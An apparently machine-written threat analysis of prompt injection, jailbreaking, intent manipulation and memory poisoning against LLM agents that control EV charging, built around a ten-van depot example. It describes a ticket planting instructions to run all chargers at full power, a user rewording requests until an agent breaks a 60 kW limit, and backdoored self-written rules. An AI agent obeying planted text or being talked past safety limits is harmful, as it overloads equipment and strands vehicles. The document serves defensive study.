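# Prompt injection and jailbreaking of language-model agents that control EV charging and other energy systems

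## How language-model agents schedule charging

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools, such as a price feed, an optimisation program or a charger's control interface, so that its output can trigger actions. Researchers have built agents to schedule electric-vehicle (EV) charging, run household appliances when electricity is cheap, and diagnose faults on simulated grids. Prompt injection and jailbreaking use hostile text to steer the model, and can make an agent that controls chargers issue a command that leaves a car without charge or overloads a cable.

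### Who takes part in charging, and what passes between them

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Oriented Optimization of Electric Vehicle Systems*, put a typical charge at half an hour to two hours, compared with about two minutes to refuel at a petrol pump. Many cars also stay plugged in at home or at work for longer than they need to charge, so there is some choice about when to charge them.

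Several parties have an interest in that choice. The driver wants a certain amount of energy by a certain time. The site operator runs the chargers in a car park, depot or public station, and must keep their combined draw below the site limit, the most power the site may take through its grid connection. The distribution company runs the local cables and transformers. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Internet of Electric Vehicles* (Zhang, Niyato and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual exchange, in which the distribution company asks site operators and smart-home owners to raise or lower consumption during a given period. They then reschedule the charging of their connected cars, allowing for solar output and any on-site battery.

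An aggregator is a company that controls many chargers, batteries or solar units as one resource. *Research on a Two-Layer Demand Response Framework for Electric Vehicle Users* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ways an aggregator can shift charging. It can change the price and let drivers respond, or it can reduce or delay the charging directly. Direct control is more sensitive for security because one command can reach many chargers without any driver making a decision.

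Three kinds of message connect these parties. ISO 15118, an international standard for communication between vehicle and charger, lets a car identify itself, communicate its energy needs and agree a charging schedule. Through the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), the charger sends meter readings and fault reports to the operator's management software, and the software sends back start, stop and power-limit commands. Demand-response signals from the grid side carry a price, a request to change consumption or an instruction to reduce it. An LLM agent for charging would normally work in or beside the management software, where it can receive requests in ordinary language, read live data and send commands.

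### The scheduling problem in symbols

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for power engineers, states the problem compactly. It divides the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes ($\Delta t = 0.25$ hours), numbered $t = 0$ to $95$. Each charging session $i$ has an arrival slot $a_i$, a departure slot $d_i$, a requested energy $E_i^{\text{req}}$ in kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a charger limit $\bar p_i$ in kilowatts (kW). The site limit in slot $t$ is $\bar P_t$ and the electricity price is $c_t$. The optimiser chooses $p_{i,t}$, the power that session $i$ receives in slot $t$, and computes $u_i$, the energy that the car still lacks when it leaves.

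$$\min_{p,\,u}\;\; \sum_i \sum_{t=0}^{95} c_t\, p_{i,t}\, \Delta t \;+\; \lambda \sum_i u_i$$

subject to

$$p_{i,t} = 0 \;\text{ outside } [a_i, d_i), \qquad 0 \le p_{i,t} \le \bar p_i, \qquad \sum_i p_{i,t} \le \bar P_t,$$

$$\Delta t \sum_{t=a_i}^{d_i-1} p_{i,t} + u_i = E_i^{\text{req}}, \qquad u_i \ge 0.$$

The first term of the objective is the electricity bill, and the second is a penalty for undelivered energy. The constraints allow charging only while the car is present and keep each session within its charger limit and the total within the site limit. The last line requires delivered and undelivered energy to add up to the energy requested.

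Rojas and colleagues set the penalty $\lambda$ for shortfall at one million dollars per kWh, while their electricity prices are 12 cents off-peak and 45 cents from 4 pm to 9 pm. The penalty is so much larger that the optimiser delivers as much energy as the limits allow and only then reduces cost. Because shortfall is penalised rather than forbidden, the problem still has a solution on crowded days, when some cars must leave undercharged. The penalty is the same for every car, so the formulation has no rule for choosing which ones. The formulation is linear, so a standard solver finds the best possible schedule in under a second.

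That guarantee covers only the problem as entered, and the solver cannot detect a wrong departure time. One car in the tutorial arrives at 6 pm, leaves at 10 pm and needs 20 kWh; the times become slots 72 and 88. Suppose its charger can supply 7 kW. The cheapest plan delivers 13 kWh before 9 pm and the other 7 kWh in the last, cheaper hour, for 6.69 dollars. If the departure time is mistakenly entered as midnight, the cheapest plan waits until after 9 pm and costs 2.40 dollars. That schedule meets every constraint as entered, but a driver who returns at 10 pm has received at most 7 kWh.

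### An agent built around the optimiser

Rojas and colleagues build their scheduling agent, EVAgent, on what they call the solver-grounded design rule. Under this rule, the system may report a numerical result only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request and explains the outcome, while the solver does the arithmetic.

The user sends a request in ordinary language, such as a list of seven cars with their arrival times, departure times and energy needs. The model extracts the parameters of each session and converts clock times into slot numbers, and the agent prompts the user for any missing information. The model then calls the optimiser with those parameters. The optimiser solves the problem above and returns the full schedule with its cost, the peak load, the undelivered energy and the share of sessions served in full.

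Next, the agent passes the result to a separate checking routine, which looks for charging outside a session's window, breaches of the charger or site limits, and energy shortfalls. If the result fails, the design rule requires the system to report the failure and forbids it from changing a number without saying so. The model then writes a summary for the user, taking each figure from the optimiser's output. In the seven-car example, all the cars received their energy, and the load peaked at 17.38 kW against a site limit of 50 kW.

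Rojas and colleagues tested the design on 20 days of charging records from a site at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. They compared the solver alone, EVAgent, and a model that had to write the whole schedule without tools. They ran the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaged five runs.

| Method | Cost (US dollars) | Peak load (kW) | Undelivered energy (kWh) | Sessions served in full | Checker flags |
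|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 100.83 | 47.35 | 27.82 | 71.31% | 15.80 |
| EVAgent, with either model | 100.83 | 47.35 | 27.82 | 71.31% | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o writing the schedule | 95.29 | 76.90 | 209.47 | 36.36% | 121.62 |
| Sonnet 4.6 writing the schedule | 62.84 | 28.07 | 264.61 | 27.93% | 97.54 |

The models that wrote their own schedules look cheaper because they delivered less energy. GPT-4o left 7.5 times as much energy undelivered as the solver, and Sonnet 4.6 left 9.5 times as much. Rojas and colleagues write that both models exceeded the 50 kW site limit. GPT-4o's average peak was above that limit. Sonnet 4.6's average peak was 28.07 kW, so its breaches must have occurred on particular days or runs, and its main failure was charging too little. The solver's shortfall comes from the site limit, which leaves too little power for everyone on the busiest days.

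Rojas and colleagues point out that EVAgent's match with the solver is expected, because the agent calls that same solver. Their experiment measures how often the language model introduces an error by misreading a request or misreporting a figure, which never happened over these 20 days. EVAgent took about 30 seconds per request, compared with less than one for the solver alone, but it accepts free-form language and follow-up questions, such as what happens if a charger is out of service.

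No one in this test tried to mislead the agent, so the result supports its reliability in ordinary use but doesn't show how it would behave if someone did. A constraint check uses the departure time it is given, so it would accept the midnight schedule in the example above.

### How much authority the model has

EVAgent chooses the inputs to an optimiser, while other published systems give the model less authority or much more. Rojas and colleagues distinguish between read tools, which fetch or compute information, and write tools, which change something outside the agent by sending a control command, updating a schedule or submitting a market bid. They recommend safeguards for write tools, such as simulation, rule checks or human approval. That division can be split further into four degrees of authority.

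Agents with the least control only answer questions. PFAgent, another system in the same tutorial, takes questions about electricity networks, runs a power-flow solver and reports the results. In one example, a user asks for voltage violations on a standard 14-node test network, and the agent lists three nodes with voltages above the permitted maximum. A person then decides what to do, though a wrong answer could still lead to a bad decision.

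At the next degree of control, the LLM sets an optimiser's inputs or weights, as in EVAgent. *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also takes this approach. It models a public station with solar panels and a battery, where a controller learns by trial and error how to set prices, charging power and the flow from the grid. The LLM receives a description of current conditions and assigns weights to station profit, driver satisfaction and grid load in the reward from which the controller learns. It thus influences which power levels the controller comes to prefer without selecting them itself. *Large Language Model-Assisted Planning of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and Wang, 2025) is a milder case, in which the LLM drafts the equations for deciding where to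 build chargers and a human planner works through the draft with it.

A model can also write the control code. In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization*, Purnananda, Wruck and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o write a Python function that decides every five minutes whether a home charger should charge the car, draw power from it or do nothing, with a limit of 7 kW in either direction. They ran each version in a simulator with data from one household in New South Wales, and fed its profit and errors back to the model for revision. The best prompting strategy reached 118% of the baseline profit. They argue that an engineer can read the finished code, which is hard to do with a trained neural network. This also helps security if someone inspects the code before it is installed.

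Agents have the most control when they issue commands. In a variant of the same experiment, Purnananda and colleagues had the model return the charging power itself while the simulation ran. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) had an agent pick the start time for a six-hour charge under conditions such as having the car ready by 7 am. The agent had a calculator that added up prices over each possible window. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to five models, each of which set start times for a car charger, a washing machine and a dishwasher.

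The models in that study did well on ordinary days. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, found the cheapest schedule in every run when it called its tools through a structured interface. The models in the tutorial's comparison produced poor schedules, but their task was different. They had to write out a power value for every car in every slot without help, whereas Jonah and colleagues asked for one start time per appliance and supplied a tool that finds cheap windows.

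The results were worse when the cheapest schedule conflicted with a limit. In one set of tests the household could draw no more than 9 kW, so the 7.4 kW car charger and the 2 kW washing machine could not run together. GPT-4o-mini broke the cap in every run. Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash respected it, but in another test both stated a 6:30 am deadline correctly and then set a start time half an hour too late to meet it. Jonah and colleagues conclude that a separate program should check each schedule before any appliance acts on it. None of these failures involved an attacker, so some of the unsafe commands seen in attack tests would occur anyway.

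All the charging systems described here are research prototypes that ran in simulators or on archived data. The seven-day "rolling deployment" reported by Jonah and colleagues replayed a past week with no physical appliances. Their public web demonstration offers energy advice. The study closest to real operation in their review tested LLM-mediated heating and cooling control in occupied offices, where the agent affected an actual building. These papers show that the higher degrees of authority are technically feasible, but they provide little evidence of how many charging companies have adopted them.

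### What the attack terms mean

Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in how the hostile instructions reach the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types them. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker plants them in material that the agent reads while working, such as a maintenance ticket, a document or a tool's reply. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, makes the same distinction.

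A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its training or its operator's rules forbid. Papers differ on how sharply to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists jailbreaking apart from prompt-based attacks, while *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) treats both as inputs that make a model ignore its constraints. The categories overlap when a user talks a charging agent into exceeding the site limit, which is both a direct injection and a jailbreak. An indirect injection need not break any rule. For example, delaying a car's charging until 3 am is a normal command, but it is harmful here because nobody entitled to give it did so.

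Intent manipulation means misstating a user's goals or needs in well-formed requests that contain no suspicious instructions, so that the agent pursues the wrong objective. The midnight departure in the earlier example would have been intent manipulation if it had been a lie.

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, its document library or the agent's memory. Rojas and colleagues note that a faulty rule in an agent's long-term memory carries over into every later run. False data injection falsifies live measurements, such as meter or charger readings, so that software works from an incorrect picture of the physical system. It predates LLM agents and can mislead a conventional optimiser just as well as a language model. Zhang, Niyato and colleagues list it among the established threats to charging systems.

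Some harmful instructions do not come from an attacker. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls cases that arise in harmless interactions "unintentional prompt injection." For example, an agent could find an old work order telling staff to run a charger at full power for a test and treat it as current.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The weakness behind prompt injection follows from how these models produce text. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Rojas and colleagues write the probability it assigns to a sequence of $T$ tokens as

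$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ (here a place in the text, no longer a time slot) and $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. For a charging agent, $w_{<t}$ includes the operator's rules, the driver's request, the documents the agent has looked up and the replies from its tools. All of it influences what comes next. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what authority that person had.

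This is more serious in an agent because an agent works in a loop. It takes an action, receives an observation, adds the observation to its text and generates the next action from all of that text. A sentence in a maintenance ticket therefore enters the same sequence as the operator's instructions and can affect the next command. Developers mark the different parts of the sequence and train models to give the operator's part priority, which makes a model more likely to do so but does not guarantee it. *ECLIPSE* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents, attributes prompt injection to LLMs being unable to reliably distinguish trusted instructions from unauthorised ones.

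The optimiser in EVAgent takes the requested energy as a number in a fixed field, so nothing entered there can change the objective or remove the site limit. This protects the calculation from hostile text, but not from a false value that a driver misstated, a compromised meter supplied or the language model took from an injected instruction.

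## Threat analysis: how hostile text and false data become unsafe commands

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, what they know, and which parts of a system they can write to or change. Researchers use one to work out which harms are possible before running any tests. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a threat model for agents that operate a transmission grid. The attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads and knows which commands its tools accept, but cannot send commands to the equipment directly. The attacker wants the agent to issue a valid command that overloads a line, cuts off part of the network or disconnects too many customers.

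The same reasoning applies to charging. In a small example depot, ten delivery vans return in the evening and plug into ten 11 kW chargers that share a 60 kW site limit. Each van needs 44 kWh and leaves eight hours later. The fleet needs 440 kWh and the connection can supply 60 × 8 = 480 kWh, so an untampered schedule can charge every van and leave 40 kWh of the site's capacity unused. The ten chargers could together draw 110 kW, nearly twice the site limit, so their combined power must be restricted. An LLM agent reads the bookings, tickets and prices and sets the schedule.

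### Who can write to what the agent reads

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by trust. It treats the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and tool outputs as untrusted. Training data and document libraries fall in between, because most researchers assume they are sound but some study attacks on them.

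A depot doesn't fit this scheme neatly. A driver is a user, but has authority over only one van. A tariff bulletin arrives through a tool, yet the agent has to act on it. Wang, Li and colleagues call tasks like acting on the bulletin "context-dependent", meaning that what the agent reads may determine what it does. They argue that many defences score well because the usual tests contain few such tasks. A defence that makes the agent ignore outside text would also stop it from using the prices and forecasts it needs for scheduling.

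The table applies this to the depot.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Decision it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Driver messages | Drivers, or anyone using a driver's phone or account | Energy and departure time for one van |
| Booking notes | Drivers, dispatchers and fleet customers | Which vans take priority, and by when |
| Maintenance tickets | Staff, contractors, and the public if the site has an open fault form | Which chargers run, and at what power |
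| Tariff and weather bulletins | The energy supplier or forecaster, or anyone who compromises the feed | The hours in which the whole fleet charges |
| Vendor documents | The charger maker, the installer, and anyone who can edit the document library | The procedures and equipment limits that the agent applies |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or outside supplier of each tool | Which tool the agent calls, and with what settings |
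| Messages from other agents | Whoever runs or has compromised the other agent | Prices and power offers in a negotiation |
| Stored memory | The agent, from whatever it read earlier | Default assumptions on later nights |
| Telemetry | Meters, chargers and cars, or whoever has compromised them | The agent's figures for spare power and for energy still needed |

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) assumes an outsider who can alter messages sent through a public channel, knows roughly what the system is for, and never sees its output. This attacker needs the least access of any in this literature. In the paper's example, the attacker edits a customer's blackout report so that the model classifies it as a thank-you letter. An open fault form at a charging site would give a similar outsider a way to write to the agent.

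Some entry points are easy to overlook because they don't look like messages. *SEAL* (2026) lists retrieved memories and tool descriptions among the places where an attacker can embed instructions. A tool description is the short text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) adds the case of a compromised plug-in that is already installed when an honest user makes a legitimate request.

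Some charging designs depend on messages between agents. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe one in which a driver's agent and a station's agent negotiate over a shared platform. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, points out that natural language in such designs serves as data, control logic and communication protocol at once, so an offer from another agent can also carry an instruction.

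Even purely numeric telemetry can change what the model decides. In the public charging station that Zhang, Xie and colleagues simulate, a false reading of low grid load could lead the LLM to give the grid too little weight in the reward used to train the charging controller.

The entry points also differ in how widely one false input spreads. A driver's message affects one van, whereas a tariff bulletin affects all ten vans and every other depot that subscribes to the same feed.

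### An instruction planted in a ticket

In an example from Rafy, someone alters a work order to instruct the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command names a real line and has every field filled in correctly, so it passes a format check. But opening the line can isolate part of the network or push power onto neighbouring lines that cannot carry it.

At the depot, the operator asks the agent to plan the night's charging, and the agent checks open maintenance tickets for chargers that are out of service. One ticket contains planted instructions, presented as a commissioning test, to run every charger at full power. If the model treats the test as part of the job and can command the chargers directly, it sets all ten to 11 kW. The site's demand then rises to 110 kW on a connection meant for 60 kW. Either a protective device disconnects the depot,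 which leaves the vans uncharged, or the cable and transformer carry more than their rating.

An optimiser placed between the model and the chargers blocks this path only if the model cannot change the optimiser's limits. The scheduling tool that Rojas and colleagues give EVAgent accepts a different site limit, a list of disabled chargers and extra sessions, so that users can ask what-if questions. This is useful for planning, but in a live depot it would let an injected instruction raise the site limit from 60 to 110, and the solver would return a schedule that stays within the false limit. A checking routine would catch the error if it held its own copy of the limit, but not if it took the limit from the same tool call.

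Restricting which tools an agent may use doesn't solve the problem either. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) defines a successful prompt injection formally. Let $f(x, s)$ be the tool calls that an agent makes on input $x$ in system state $s$, let $\delta$ be the planted text, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}$ be the calls that the agent has permission to make. The attack succeeds if

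$$f(x \,\|\, \delta,\, s) \neq f(x, s) \quad\text{and}\quad \exists\, t \in f(x \,\|\, \delta,\, s) \;\text{ with }\; t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}},$$

where $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. In words, the planted text changes what the agent does, and at least one of the resulting calls is outside its permissions. The depot agent has permission to set charging power, since that is its job. If the permissions name tools without restricting the values passed to them, then setting all ten chargers to 11 kW is an authorised call. The definition would not count it as an attack, and an access list written the same way would let it through.

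Planted text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent mistakes planted text for trusted data, such as the name of a message's author, and continues the user's task using false information.

### An authorised user who talks the agent past a limit

Suppose instead that the tickets contain nothing malicious and the attacker is a dispatcher with a valid login. The dispatcher wants the fleet ready in four hours and asks the agent to charge all ten vans at full power. The agent declines because its instructions set a 60 kW limit, but the dispatcher keeps rewording the request until the agent complies. The result is the same 110 kW load. Stronger passwords or a better-protected ticket system would not have prevented this, because the dispatcher was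 allowed to use the agent, though not to raise the limit.

The system described in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* checks what the user types against more than 50 text patterns before anything reaches the model, including patterns for attempts to override instructions or claim an administrator's role. It also keeps battery capacity and appliance settings within fixed bounds, whatever the model outputs. The bounds are the better protection against a jailbreak because they lie outside the model, so a reworded request that gets past the patterns still cannot change them. The paper leaves adversarial testing by security experts to future work.

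Li and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their analysis, arguing that every LLM application faces them and that they are not specific to power grids. This is reasonable when the model's rules concern offensive text or personal information, but less convincing when an agent's rules include a power limit, since breaking that rule has an electrical effect. They do include one case that is close to a jailbreak, in which an insider with legitimate access to a control-room assistant persuades it to reveal raw grid data that it was instructed only to summarise.

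### False needs in well-formed requests

In intent manipulation, the attacker sends only ordinary requests. Suppose someone with access to the booking system changes the departure time of all ten vans from eight hours ahead to four. Each van now appears to need 44 kWh in four hours, which is 11 kW, the most its charger can supply, and the fleet appears to need 110 kW.

The agent overloads the connection unless something enforces the site limit. With the limit enforced, the site delivers at most 60 × 4 = 240 kWh by the false departure time, or 24 kWh per van if shared equally. The optimiser described earlier has no rule for sharing, so it could instead fill five vans, put 20 kWh into a sixth and give the other four none. It allows no charging after the stated departure, so it then stops, although the vans stay plugged in for another four hours. It reports a shortfall of 200 kWh, which gives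 a person a chance to notice the problem.

A false request for 5 kWh per van gives no such warning. The fleet appears to need only 50 kWh in eight hours, well within the limit. The optimiser delivers it, reports that it served every session in full, and shows a low electricity bill. In the morning each van is 39 kWh short and the fleet cannot do its rounds. No equipment has exceeded its rating, and the false request contains no suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

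Lying to a charging scheduler was a known problem before LLM agents. *Detection of Lying Electrical Vehicles in Charging Coordination Application Using Deep Learning* (2020) considers cars that understate how full their batteries are, either throughout the day or only at chosen hours. If an LLM agent accepts free text, a believable story in a booking note can also change the numbers without anyone editing a numerical field.

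Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates*, explain why such lies are hard to detect. In their threat model, a compromised but authorised component, such as a driver's app, sends valid requests with a false energy need, start time or departure time. They judge each request partly by its implied rate, the energy requested divided by the time available. In one ordinary session, a driver asked for 38.87 kWh over eight hours, an implied rate of 4.86 kW. The honest vans have a similar implied rate of 5.5 kW, which the false departure time doubles to 11 kW.

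Honest drivers change their requests too. Chen and colleagues examined 1,213 real charging sessions at the California Institute of Technology and found 51 genuine revisions of energy or departure time. One driver halved a request from 68 to 34 kWh, and another raised one from 28.6 to 42.9 kWh and moved the departure back by 22 minutes. A rule that treated every change as an attack would have blocked these drivers. Chen and colleagues warn that the records may not contain every edit, so the 51 revisions don't show how often drivers revise their requests.

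The six types of attack are aimed at the grid, so they all raise demand or concentrate it in the evening peak, from 4 pm to 9 pm. None involves requesting too little energy, so the 5 kWh request falls outside the threat model even though it uses the same interface. A detector that performs well on the six types might therefore miss it.

*Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* (2026) considers compromised cars that misreport their energy need, time window or maximum power. It treats them as honest cars with those requirements, which "must charge and pay accordingly", and suggests adding separate detectors. Having to pay may discourage drivers from exaggerating their needs to get ahead of others. It does little to deter someone who falsifies another person's request, because the victim pays, and it doesn't deter requests for too little energy,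 because they cost the attacker nothing.

### Poisoned records that act later

Data poisoning separates the attack from its effect in time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, write the classic version, in which the attacker corrupts training data, as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_t, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; h_\theta(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p).$$

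In the inner problem, the developer selects the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the training error $h_\theta$ on the data $D_{\text{tr}}$, which now include the attacker's records $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker selects $D_p$ to maximise the finished model's error $L$ on the test data $D_t$. At the depot, false charging histories could train a forecasting model to predict that the vans will usually return with nearly full batteries. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* gives a similar example from transport, in which a traffic-management model learns false causes from invented reports, leading to unsafe routing later.

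Agents are easier targets because they also consult documents and memories, which an attacker can alter without waiting for anyone to retrain a model. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* considers an attack on a document library that several agents share. The attacker adds a false entry written to match a particular query, and every agent that runs that query gets the false answer. An affected agent may then add more false entries to the library. If a charging company kept one library for all its depots, a single page giving the wrong normal overnight charge, such as 5 kWh, could affect every depot.

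*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies agents that write procedures for themselves from past tasks. The attacker submits tasks through ordinary channels, and the agent derives a harmful rule from them. The agent works normally until a later task contains a trigger that activates the rule. The paper distinguishes rules that add an unwanted action to a correct answer from rules that make the answer itself wrong. The second kind is harder to plant because the agent's self-improvement process tends to keep rules that work. A rule that schedules 5 kWh instead of 44 would be of the second kind.

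If the attacker succeeded, the physical effect would be the same as that of the false 5 kWh request, but the evidence would be in a different place. The driver messages, tickets and meter readings from the night the vans failed to charge would all be accurate, so an investigator would have to search back through the agent's memory or library for an entry that might be weeks old.

### Three kinds of harm, and what could detect them

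The example has already shown two kinds of harm. One is a local overload, where the depot draws more power than its connection can carry. The other is a failure of service within limits, where every electrical value is acceptable but the vans still can't leave.

The third kind, synchronised load, appears only across many sites. Suppose a thousand such depots read the same tariff feed, and a false bulletin announces a cheap period starting at 6 pm. Every depot begins to charge at 60 kW at the same moment, and together they draw 60 MW, although each obeys its own limit. Normal charging spread evenly over the same eight hours would average 55 MW, so the attack mainly changes the timing of the load rather than its total. Load that would have built up as vans came back, or waited until late evening, arrives all at once, possibly on top of the evening peak. The effect on voltage and frequency depends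 on the network and has to be worked out with a grid simulation.

*Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* considers whether an attacker can make some cars pay more than others. It does not cover a false signal sent identically to every car, which cannot create that difference but can make a thousand depots start charging at the same time.

| Harm | In the example | Check on site power | Check against the vans' real needs | Check across sites |
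|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local overload | 110 kW through a 60 kW connection | Detects it | Does not | Not at a single site |
| Failure of service within limits | 24 kWh or 5 kWh per van instead of 44 kWh | Does not | Detects it | Does not |
| Synchronised load | 60 MW starting at once | Does not | Does not | Detects it |

The most dependable check on site power measures the draw at the grid connection and reduces charging when it nears the 60 kW limit. It works whether the high draw comes from an injected ticket, a jailbreak or a mistake, provided the agent cannot change the limit and the meter reads accurately. A physics gate is a program outside the agent that predicts each command's physical effect and blocks unsafe commands. It gives similar protection to more of the network.

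Neither can judge whether the goal behind a command is legitimate, as Rafy says of the gate in *TwinGridShield*. *SiLR* (2026), a paper on checking grid agents' commands, includes an attack of this type, in which the manipulated agent sends settings that stay within every limit but change so little that the network never recovers from its fault. The 5 kWh schedule is the equivalent at a depot.

Detecting a failure of service requires information about what the vans need, and it must come from a source the attacker hasn't reached. That source could be the battery level each van reports when it plugs in, the next day's delivery routes, or the energy the same van took on previous nights. A human approver needs this information as much as a program does, because someone shown only a summary in which every session is fully served has no reason to refuse.

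A party that can observe many sites, such as the aggregator or the distribution company, has to check for synchronised load. *TwinGridShield* describes a prototype that evaluates one action at a time against one snapshot of the grid. If each depot used this kind of check, a thousand simultaneous starts could be approved because each was acceptable on its own. A small random delay at each depot would spread out the increase in load even if nobody detected the false bulletin.

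### The early analysis, and what later work added

*Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a short article, was the first threat analysis of LLMs in power systems. It considered models that forecast demand, draft schedules and answer operators' questions, which are more limited than agents that control energy systems, and identified four threats.

One threat is theft of information. An assistant that many departments use holds a lot of operating data, and an attacker who gains access can ask for it. Ruan and colleagues connect this to false data injection, which researchers have studied since 2009. Such attacks require at least partial knowledge of the grid's real-time condition. Outsiders have found this hard to get, but an assistant that reveals too much could supply it. Another threat is that someone degrades the model's performance by altering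 its training data or, after deployment, its internal parameters.

The threat called semantic divergence is the closest to prompt injection. The attacker changes the question on its way to the model, or the answer on its way back, so that an operator who asks for the real-time load receives the historical load. At the depot, this could lead the operator to add a van when the site is already drawing 60 kW. The remaining threat is denial of service, in which a flood of queries, or a few very demanding ones, makes the model unavailable, perhaps during an emergency.

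In each of these cases the model mainly advises, so the harm usually depends on what a person does after getting wrong advice or no advice. The article contains no experiment and proposes general precautions, such as limiting access to sensitive data, validating inputs and outputs, and keeping people involved in decisions.

The following year, Li and colleagues described Ruan and colleagues' work as the only earlier work on LLM risks in power systems, and criticised it for lacking a full threat model and any validation. They specified what each attacker can do and know, and tried their attacks on five widely used models, which still only classified messages and answered questions.

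The larger change came when researchers gave models tools. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this change, for AI in general, as a move from harmful output to harmful action. It orders attacks by how much access the attacker needs, how much the system can do by itself and how far the damage can spread. Rafy's threat model covers harmful action in power grids, since its agent proposes switching and generation commands that software can carry out.

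*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier studies of grid agents and finds none in which the attacker corrupts the evidence that both the agent and its safety gate rely on. If a charging depot's meter reads 20 kW too low, the agent plans to use spare power that doesn't exist, and a safety gate that uses the same meter approves the plan.

### How often such attacks succeed

A threat model can establish that a path exists, but not how often an attack along it would work. For the planted ticket, the chance of physical harm is a product of several conditional probabilities:

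$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{plant}) \cdot P(\text{read}) \cdot P(\text{obey}) \cdot P(\text{pass}) \cdot P(\text{damage}).$$

For an attack to cause harm, the attacker must get the text into a ticket, the agent must read that ticket, the model must follow the text, the command must pass any checks, and the equipment must be unable to cope. The probability of each step assumes that the step before it has happened. The reasoning above shows only that none of these probabilities has to be zero. Laboratory tests mostly measure how often the model follows the text. Even if that rate is high, an attack is unlikely to succeed at a site where such commands almost never pass the checks.

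The 5 kWh request needs a different calculation because the model never obeys a hostile instruction. The agent does its job correctly using a false number, so even a model that resisted every injection would strand the fleet.

Some figures in threat papers are assumptions that can be mistaken for measured success rates. In Rafy's experiment, a random process stands in for the manipulated agent and proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.84. Rafy chose that value to exercise the safety check, and states that it does not measure how often a real model follows injected text. Chen and colleagues also used generated attacks, which they based on real charging sessions, because labelled examples from the field are scarce. A depot operator can use these analyses to find missing checks, but needs measured success rates and records of real incidents to decide which check to build first.

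## Grid simulations: what manipulated charging can do

The last term in that product, the chance that the equipment cannot cope, depends on cables, transformers and generators. Power engineers study it with simulations, which assume that an attacker already controls some chargers, or the data that chargers and cars report, and calculate the effect on the grid. None of the simulations in this section needs an LLM. They indicate how much harm a hijacked charging agent could do if it controlled the same chargers or data, but not how likely a hijacking is.

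### Heat, voltage and frequency

Current heats every conductor it flows through, and the heat grows with the square of the current. When the ten-van depot draws 110 kW instead of 60 kW, it uses about 1.8 times the power and produces about 3.4 times the heat in its supply cable. Cables and transformers take time to warm up, so a brief overload may do no harm, but one that lasts for hours can damage insulation. Fuses and circuit breakers are meant to cut the supply before that damage occurs.

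Current also lowers the voltage along a cable. On a three-phase feeder with line voltage $V$ and resistance $R$ in each conductor, a load of power $P$ draws a current $I = P/(\sqrt{3}\,V)$. The line voltage falls by $\sqrt{3}\,IR = RP/V$, so as a fraction of the original voltage the drop is

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{RP}{V^2}.$$

On a 400 V feeder with a resistance of 0.1 ohm, the voltage drop is about 0.1 × 60,000 / 160,000, or 3.75%, at 60 kW and 6.9% at 110 kW. This approximation slightly underestimates the drop, because a charger that holds its power constant draws more current as the voltage falls. Solving the circuit exactly gives 3.9% and 7.4%.

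Britain's Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 set the lower limit for low-voltage supplies at 6% below the declared voltage. The European standard EN 50160 allows a drop of 10% for most of the week. If the feeder starts at 400 V, the depot's voltage stays within both limits at 60 kW but falls below the British limit at 110 kW. In practice, the result also depends on the voltage at the transformer and how much power the neighbours are using.

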